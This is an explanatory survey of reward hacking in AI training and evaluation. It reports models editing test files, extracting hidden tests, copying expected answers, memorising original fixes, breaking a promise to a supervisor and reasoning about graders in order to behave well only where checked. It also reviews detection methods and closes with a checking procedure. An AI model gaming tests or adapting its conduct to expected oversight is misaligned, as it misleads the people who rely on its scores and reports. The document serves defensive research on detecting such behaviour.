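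The audit gives the share of logs that contain cheating, but not benchmark scores before and after removing it. By a rough estimate from its counts, treating every case as a failure would lower o4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified by 1.0 point and o3's by 0.4. On CVE-Bench, the success rate over all logs would fall by at least 4.8 points. One loophole could affect a single model's score much more, since each task is worth 6.7 points. CAISI also cites a larger effect from Scale AI, whose agents performed about 15% worse when it blocked their access to Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. Some of that drop could come from losing legitimate information.

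Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one Cybench analysis guessed the answer to at least one puzzle from contextual clues, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none of the guesses was right. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the scoring system restores those files before grading. How often cheating succeeds therefore depends heavily on how well the benchmark's builders have secured it.

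### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified also has the opposite fault. Each of its 500 problems gives a model a description of a real bug and the code from before the fix. The model has to pass all the tests without seeing them. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked any fault they found. The reviewers judged 82 problems (59.4%) to have serious faults in the tests or the description.

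| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check features the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function by a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs that the original developers fixed at once, but the description covers only one.

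The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But the audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are faulty. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

Some models did pass faulty problems, which makes the scores harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. An overly strict test therefore favors a model that has seen the original fix over a capable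 programmer who works from the description.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has harder and longer tasks, after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Coding agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The two counts aren't fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

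SWE-bench Pro can fail correct solutions and pass incorrect ones. The engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. They applied this label to 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent-assisted review applied it to 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the project's history.

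The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, which is 587 tasks. Even by the smaller count of broken tasks, only 531 of the public tasks were sound, so the top model passed at least 56 broken ones, whether through weak tests, a lucky guess or knowledge of the original fix.

### One model, three scores

Evaluators who find cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, faced this choice with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. For example, Sol extracted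 information about hidden tests and found source code that gave away the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops the six runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The choice of rule can therefore greatly change an estimate of the task length at which success falls to 50%.

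Each rule also rests on an assumption about what the agent would have done without the loophole. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be too harsh. Counting it as success equates finding a hidden answer with doing the work. Discarding the runs is neutral only if the agent cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

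METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get a different rate from the same model.

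### Whether models follow what they think the grader wants

A model can learn to exploit a grader without representing the grader at all. Su's policy, for example, could have learned to write headings because answers with headings earned rewards. A model could also predict what the grader will reward and change its behaviour to match. This would be harder to detect, because the model could do well on every test where the grader rewards the right thing and behave differently when it expects another grader or none.

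*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 at checkpoints from before its safety training. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about scoring or oversight that the scenario doesn't mention, such as what a hidden test might check. Metagaming became more common during training, both in tests of engineering ability and in tests of honesty and compliance. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one environment metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

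These statements are weak evidence about why a model acts a certain way. In many of the honesty and compliance tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high while metagaming was common, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell from the reasoning alone why the models took those actions. Successful reward hacking in training remained very rare. Training between the last of these checkpoints and the released o3 reduced metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in an impossible coding task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning this way in the first test or stopped writing it down.

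Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test directly whether changing what a model has learned about its grader changes its actions. They fine-tune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, that describe what the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because models may recognise the statement as a test.

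In early trials, teaching a model one party's preference gave misleading results, because the model assumed that others wanted the same thing. The team therefore trains two copies on opposite stories. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy chooses to finish the task dishonestly, the measure is

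$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader rewards finishing}) - R(\text{grader rewards honesty}).$$

The gap is large and positive for a model that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows its developer. In the main test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can complete the coding task only by using it.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
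|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing. Its behavior changed much more after it read documents saying that the grader rewards honesty, even though those documents also said that leadership wanted the task finished. In a second test, about falsifying reports, the gap was also large for the late checkpoint and small for the early one.

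The team ran a similar test on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four checkpoints and 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, their choices changed much less, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents. The test also included a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that outside researchers had trained to reward-hack. On one of the style choices, its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

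To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then checked whether the method could identify which was which. It mostly could, but on three of the four evaluations the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to the model's training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. They also can't rule out that some feature of the documents made one party more persuasive than another.

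There is good evidence that some checkpoints adapt to what they have learned about a grader. The dispute is mostly about how far this extends. Sceptics argue that much of the bad behaviour seen in everyday use looks like fixed habit. For example, a model may keep using a stock phrase that a grader once rewarded even after the user asks it to stop, which a model trying to please anyone would not do. Højmark and colleagues allow for both possibilities. They note that a model could learn one narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without a general tendency to pursue reward. They treat that tendency as specific to a type of task.

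The o3 results come from checkpoints without safety training, on coding tasks where training pressure was probably strong. In deployment, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies, though these figures cover only the models' written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic result suggesting that written reasoning can leave out a good deal. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

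Another objection is that the word "metagaming" can make ordinary inference sound suspect. A model that has to pass hidden tests has good reason to think about what they check, and the SWE-bench audits show that a model can't pass some tests without doing so. Schoen and Nitishinskaya agree that this reasoning is not harmful in itself, but they worry that a model might behave well only where it expects someone to be checking.

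### How often it happens

Su's team published its case because it was strange, and a team with 16 uneventful runs would have had nothing to report. Even if Su's 16 runs had been a random sample of all such training runs, one case among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 30%. Even if 50 runs show no hacking, the true rate could be as high as 6%. Su doesn't say how many runs came after the prompt change.

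Small cases of grader hacking are easy to miss. Su's team noticed a jump of about 90 points, but a gradual 12-point gain from better formatting would probably have looked like ordinary learning.

The rate of cheating also depends on what the task allows the model to do. CAISI cites work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which some leading models cheated in a majority of cases on impossible versions of common benchmarks. Successful cheating appeared in about 0.3% of CAISI's own SWE-bench Verified logs, where most tasks had an honest solution. Neither figure gives the rate for a training run with a rubric grader. Estimating that rate would require choosing training runs at random and checking answers from each one against something other than the grader used to train it.

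## Methods for detecting that a grader rewards the wrong behaviour

To find out whether a policy is hacking its grader, a team needs evidence about the policy's answers that doesn't come from that grader. Methods for getting this evidence differ in what they can reveal, the resources they need and how well researchers have tested them.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it needs | How researchers tested it |
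|---|---|---|---|
| Experts mark answers from successive checkpoints | False credit, and missing criteria if they also judge whole answers | Expert time throughout training | Not in the training experiments above |
| A panel of other models re-scores the answers | False credit that the panel doesn't also give | Strong models that played no part in training | Against expert labels on ordinary answers |
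| Self-internalization gap | When the policy stops moving towards what the rubric asks for | The policy's token probabilities | Against a panel's scores in six training runs |
| An agent reads the training logs | Shortcuts that spread and keep earning rewards | Saved answers and scores | On six runs with planted biases |
| Held-out tests and file-edit checks | Code that fits only the visible tests, or changes them | Tasks with tests that a computer can run | Against human review of flagged solutions |
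| Attacks on the rubric before training | Missing or vague criteria | Many model calls for each rubric | On answer pairs and in later training |

### Fresh expert marks

OpenAI advises developers to compare a model's scores from the grader with its scores from human experts. If the grader's scores rise and the experts' scores don't, the grader is probably rewarding the wrong behaviour. The experts need to score new answers each time, because answers from before training don't show the habits the model has learned since.

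A random sample of new answers can still miss the problem. Suppose the grader credits 5,000 criteria on a fixed set of test prompts at a late checkpoint. It also credited 4,500 of these at the previous checkpoint, and 15% of those credits are wrong. The other 500 are new, and 40% of them are wrong. Overall, 17.5% of the credits are wrong, so experts who mark 100 at random will find about 17 or 18 errors, too close to 15 to show that the new credits are worse. If they mark 100 of the new credits instead, they will find about 40 errors.

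The sample should therefore include newly credited criteria and newly high-scoring answers, because training reinforces those answers, along with a random sample of the rest. The team can then estimate the overall rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of the total, which here gives 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 40% = 17.5%.

New credits contain more errors than old ones even when the policy hasn't changed. Suppose a grader credits 95% of met criteria and 20% of unmet ones, with verdicts that vary at random from run to run. If there are equal numbers of met and unmet criteria, about 17% of its credits are wrong. If it grades the same answers twice, 77% of the credits that appear only in the second run are wrong. This effect may partly explain why the exploitation rate Mahmoud and colleagues measured was already high early in training. A fair comparison is between new credits from an early interval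 and new credits from a late one.

The next question is how many to mark. If experts find a share $\hat p$ of $n$ credits to be wrong, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval for the true rate, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If 15 of 100 sampled credits are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of wrong credits is about 9% to 23%. If 40 are wrong, it is about 31% to 50%. A rise from 15 to 40 is very unlikely to be chance, and the true increase is probably between 13 and 37 points. A rise from 15 to 25 is much less certain, because the interval for the increase runs from −1 to 21 points. The team would need about 250 credits in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size.

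Verdicts on the same answer are often related, so sampling one criterion from each of 100 answers is better than sampling five from each of 20.

Expert error also affects the result. Suppose a single physician marks each credit and errs 14% of the time in either direction, as in the earlier example. Even if the grader made no mistakes, the physicians would reject 14 credits in 100. If they rejected 15, the true rate of wrong credits would be only about 1%, and if they rejected 40, it would be about 36%. The rise between checkpoints is therefore more trustworthy than the rate at either checkpoint. Having two experts mark each item and discuss their disagreements would make those rates more accurate.

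The team should mix answers from different checkpoints and hide the training step and the grader's verdict, so that the experts don't look harder for faults in answers from later checkpoints. Some of the experts should also compare whole answers without the rubric, to catch criteria that it lacks.

None of the training experiments above had domain experts grade outputs from successive checkpoints. The argument for doing so is based on statistical reasoning and on the weaknesses of cheaper methods, most of which use another language model as the reference.

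### Re-scoring by other models

A panel of models can re-score every checkpoint for much less than experts would charge. This works well if the panel's mistakes differ from the training grader's. If three graders each wrongly credit 20% of unmet criteria and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly credit only 0.8% of them. If they all make the same errors, the figure stays at 20% however many graders are added.

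*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how much the errors of five graders overlap, using 5,003 criterion judgments from seven benchmarks with human labels. Two of the graders, Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity, are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The other three are ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Because decision models work so differently, they might make different errors.

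For each decision model, the researchers took its 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of items, most of them rated on a scale. They then counted how often the language models had given the same wrong answer. The baseline was how often each language model gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label.

| Source of the errors | Language models tested | Repeated the error | Expected from independent errors |
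|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Cheaper models | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Jev | Higher-priced models | 94.8% | 52.0% |
| Decider | Cheaper models | 86.5% | 47.9% |
| Decider | Higher-priced models | 79.8% | 47.8% |

A median vote was not clearly more accurate than the best single grader in any of the conditions Rao and Callison-Burch tried. The median verdict of the three cheaper language models matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 items.

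Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of an unclear item. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where those people disagreed. The human raters also had each benchmark's own instructions, whereas the graders received rewritten criteria that may have left out some conventions. Ratings on a scale also differ from the yes-or-no verdicts that most rubrics use. On HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria, the language models repeated 44.4% of Decider's confident errors. That is still well above the 24.8% expected by chance, but a second grader could catch more of the errors there than on scaled ratings.

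The panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' training experiments may have a similar weakness. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but the members' macro F1 against experts was only about 0.80. These figures are only roughly comparable because they use different measures on different answers. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel and the training graders could share blind spots.

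If the panel is lenient in the same way as the training grader, it gives the same false credit and the hacking goes undetected. A panel that is too strict can make valid credit look like hacking, because it rejects criteria that experts would accept. Experts who review only the cases where the panel and the grader disagree will miss false credit that both gave, so they should also check a sample of the new credits that both accepted. If they find no errors in a sample of 100, the true error rate in that group is probably below about 3%.

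When choosing a panel, a team can look for models that are right where the training grader is wrong. A model's overall accuracy and its developer are both poor guides to this.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a measure that needs no outside grader. The self-internalization gap compares how the policy normally answers with how it answers when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, the calculation has four steps:

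1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write 10 answers to each of 300 test prompts.
2. With the rubric still in view, find the probability the policy assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) of an answer. Average the logarithms of these probabilities to get $\ell^{\text{cond}}$.
3. Remove the rubric and repeat the calculation for the same answer to get $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$.
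4. Subtract the first average from the second, and take the mean over all the answers.

With $N$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}}_{ij} - \ell^{\text{cond}}_{ij}\right).$$

Suppose the policy gives the tokens of an answer a typical probability of 0.50 when it sees the rubric and 0.40 when it doesn't. The gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or −0.22. If the probability without the rubric later rises to 0.46, the gap becomes −0.08. The policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write if it saw the rubric. The average gap is normally negative because the policy saw the rubric when it wrote the answers.

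In each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score over training was between 0.91 and 0.97. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that climb early and then flatten will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is a better test. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the training grader's score peaked at or near the end. The gap kept closing until the end of training with the strong grader, but with the weak grader it stopped closing partway through, or began to widen again.

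The timing also held for larger policies trained on medicine with the weak grader.

| Policy size | Gap closest to zero (step) | Panel score highest (step) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion | 325 | 400 |

Choosing the checkpoint by the gap would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when choosing by the training grader's score. The benefit was modest in these runs, and it is a best case because Mahmoud and colleagues located the peaks after each run had ended. A team watching a live run would have to wait several checkpoints to be sure that the gap had stopped closing.

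The gap could also have closed because the policy had become worse at following a rubric it could see. To check this, the panel scored answers that the weak-grader policies wrote while seeing the rubric. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Longer answers don't explain the pattern either, because answers grew most with the weak grader, to 4.1 times their original length in medicine, and the gap stopped closing in those runs.

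A more serious limitation is that the rubric defines the target. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing to the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. The policy was learning an incomplete rubric more thoroughly, which registers as progress on this measure. The gap can help a team decide when to stop training against a weak grader, but it can't show that a rubric rewards the wrong things. It also can't distinguish a policy that has begun to hack from one that has learned all it can.

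### An agent that reads the training logs

The CHERRL training environment adds a known bias to a grader, so researchers can test whether a detector finds it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses CHERRL to evaluate a language-model agent that reads training logs. The agent receives each answer's training step, prompt, text, total score and rubric, but not the clean score or the planted bonus.

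The agent first compares early answers with late ones and proposes a shortcut, such as a closing phrase that has become common. It then writes code to count how often the phrase appears at different steps, finds roughly where it begins to spread, and reads high-scoring answers from around that point. If the evidence supports the proposed shortcut, the agent reports the step where it started, with examples. Otherwise it is supposed to finish without an alert.

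This approach is compatible with Moya and colleagues' proof that logged verdicts alone aren't enough to detect false acceptances, because the agent also reads the answers and brings in outside information by using its own judgment about what looks like a shortcut.

The CHERRL team compared the agent with two alternatives that used the same model, Qwen3.5-plus. One was Claude Code, a general coding agent that could also analyse the files freely. The other was a fixed monitor that read three examples, including the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and couldn't compare one step with another.

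| Planted bias | Reference onset (range) | Detection agent | General coding agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, HealthBench | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | no alert |
| Lexical, HealthBench | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | no alert |
| Lexical, VerInstruct | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | no alert |
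| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |

The detection agent found all six cases and was off by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 for the general coding agent. The fixed monitor missed three of the six, whether or not it could see the scores. The detection agent cost about five cents per run.

Its explanations were less reliable than its dates. In the HealthBench lexical run, it labelled the problem as growing length, although its evidence included the planted "feel free" phrase. With a different Qwen model, it dated the HealthBench self-praise case to within one step but mislabelled the problem as a formatting template. A team that used that label to repair the grader would fix the wrong fault.

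The paper gives no false-alarm rate. All six test runs contained hacking, so a detector that always raised an alert would have missed nothing. CHERRL also produced two runs in which the policy never exploited the planted bias, which would have been a natural test for false alarms. The closest evidence comes from some detectors that raised the alert far too early. In the HealthBench self-praise case, Claude Code with one Claude model dated the onset of hacking 302 steps too early and attributed it to growing length.

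False alarms matter because hacking may be uncommon. Suppose one run in 16 contains hacking, and a detector flags every such run but also 10% of clean runs. For every 16 runs, it will raise an average of one correct alert and 1.5 false ones, so only 40% of its alerts will be right. A person would still need to check each alert.

The agent also read complete logs after training had ended, so it could compare early answers with late ones in which the shortcut is obvious. It couldn't do this during a live run. When the team limited the agent to a few tool calls, it often placed the onset near the end of the run. An earlier version, with another model, looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and placed an onset at step 631 instead of 116. People who read logs can make the same mistake, so they should sample the middle of a run as well as its ends.

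### Held-out tests, file checks and model judges

Code allows more direct checks because a computer can run it. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also held the test cases and the testing script. An agent could therefore copy the expected answers into its program or change the tests. The team looked for this in three ways:

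- It held back up to 10 of each problem's tests, and flagged programs that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one.
- It flagged any change to the test files.
- It had language models read the problem and the final program and classify the program as reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A heuristic here is a partial method that happens to suit the tests, such as always printing 0 for large inputs.

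People then reviewed 27 cases, including every case that any method had flagged as possible hacking. The next table covers three commercial agents' programs for the 145 problems with fair tests, and includes only programs that passed all the visible tests. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Final classification | Failed a hidden test | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 4 | 258 |
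| Reward hacking | 2 | 1 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 |
| Deleted the test files after passing | 0 | 5 |

Hidden tests flagged nine programs, but four of those were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The tests also missed four of the nine programs that had passed by hacking or using a heuristic. Each of the four legitimate programs failed only one hidden test, so a team could reduce false alarms by requiring two failures before flagging a program, at the risk of missing more hacks.

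In the hack that passed every test, Gemini CLI had modified the test files. A file-edit check can catch this, but it can't detect answers copied into the program itself. It also flags harmless changes, such as the five deletions, which Gabor and colleagues attribute to a habit of tidying up.

The team found that the model judges were highly effective on problems with fair tests and that hidden tests added little. However, the comparison somewhat favours the judges, because people checked only a few of the programs that no method had flagged, and the team assumed the rest were legitimate. A hack that fooled the judges and passed the other checks would probably have gone uncounted.

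Hacking was much more common on nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers. For one of these, any pair of numbers that met a condition was correct, but the tests accepted only (20250126, 1). Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, copied expected answers on four of the nine problems, but on only one of the 145 fair ones. A cluster of suspected hacks on one task is therefore a reason to inspect the task as well as the policy.

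These results don't transfer easily to rubrics, because an answer copied into a program is easier to recognise than a padded medical reply. The nearest equivalent to a hidden test is a set of criteria that the team keeps out of training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores on the two such sets moved in opposite directions during training, so a single hidden rubric could have given a misleading result.

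### Attacking the rubric before training

A team can also look for faults before any policy has exploited them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that repeatedly attacks and repairs a rubric.

In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris and places it in Asia gets full marks. RubricArmor searches for answers like this one in rounds:

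1. An attacking model reads the rubric and writes an answer that should meet every criterion despite a serious fault.
2. A grader scores the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A separate judge confirms that the fault is present and makes the answer substantially worse.
4. A repair model revises the rubric, using a record of earlier attacks so that it doesn't undo previous repairs.
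5. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the faulty answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process runs for at most seven rounds and can stop sooner if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues tested RubricArmor's rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The rubrics scored the better answer higher in 77.1% of cases on average, counting ties as half. The best competing method reached 74.0%, and rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt reached 70.1%.

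Removing either part of the method lowered the average. It fell to 71.7% when the attacker had to look for weaknesses without writing a full answer, and to 72.8% when the model wrote answers but didn't try to exploit the rubric. The gain therefore depended on combining the two.

Testing a rubric on existing answer pairs doesn't show whether it will hold up when a policy is trained against it, so the reinforcement learning results are more relevant. Policies trained with RubricArmor's rubrics performed best in 13 of 15 settings, across three policy models. This supports repairing rubrics before training, although more informative criteria could also improve benchmark results without any change in hacking.

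The method can also miss faults. In the main tests, one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, served as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer. If the model doesn't recognise a false medical claim as false, it can't confirm the fault or repair the rubric. Requiring full marks also excludes attacks that gain one undeserved point, although a policy can benefit from many such small gains. Experts could review a sample of the repaired rubrics, and a different model could act as the judge.

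### A checking procedure

The steps below combine these methods with the tests from earlier sections. Researchers have tested the main idea of each step marked "Experiment", though sometimes on a different task. Steps marked "Judgement" follow from statistics, developers' advice or the known weaknesses of other methods.

Before using the grader:

1. Have at least two experts mark ordinary answers to the team's own prompts. Report how often the grader credits unmet criteria, separately from its overall agreement with the experts. (Experiment, for ordinary answers only.)
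2. Score answers with planted errors, empty answers and reformatted answers. Work out beforehand how each change should affect the score. (Experiment.)
3. Attack the rubrics and repair them, then have an expert read a sample of the repairs. (Experiment for the repairs, judgement for the expert review.)
4. Decide how large a rise in false credit will pause training. A threshold that the team sets after seeing a high score is easy to adjust in the policy's favour. (Judgement.)

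During training:

5. At regular checkpoints, re-score answers to a fixed set of test prompts with models that don't supply the reward. Run the comparison both with and without the rubric. (Experiment.)
6. If the policy's probabilities are available, track the self-internalization gap. (Experiment for its timing, judgement for how many checkpoints to wait before stopping.)
7. Have experts mark about 100 newly credited criteria from an early interval and 100 from a later one, including some that the panel also credited. Use about 250 from each if a rise of 10 points would matter. (Judgement.)

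After a suspicious jump in the score:

8. Pause the run and keep every checkpoint and log. (Judgement.)
9. Read high-scoring answers from before, during and after the jump. Name a possible shortcut, count it across the whole run, and look closely at the steps where it begins to spread. (Experiment, on planted biases.)
10. Add the suspected feature to ordinary answers, or remove it from suspicious ones, and score them again. Confirm that the edit changed nothing else. (Experiment.)
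11. Have experts mark new credits from both sides of the jump without knowing which side each came from. If false credit has risen past the threshold, repair the grader or rubric and restart from a checkpoint before the rise. (Judgement.)

After any change of grader, rubric or policy:

12. If the grader or rubric has changed, score the same saved answers with the old and new versions. This separates a change in scoring from a change in the policy. (Judgement.)
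13. If the policy has changed, get new expert labels on its answers before correcting its scores for grader error. Error rates from another model's answers can make the estimate worse. (Experiment.)
14. Add every confirmed exploit to the tests in step 2 and run them again, even if the change was only to the wording of the grader's prompt. (Judgement, following OpenAI's advice to add edge cases as developers find them.)
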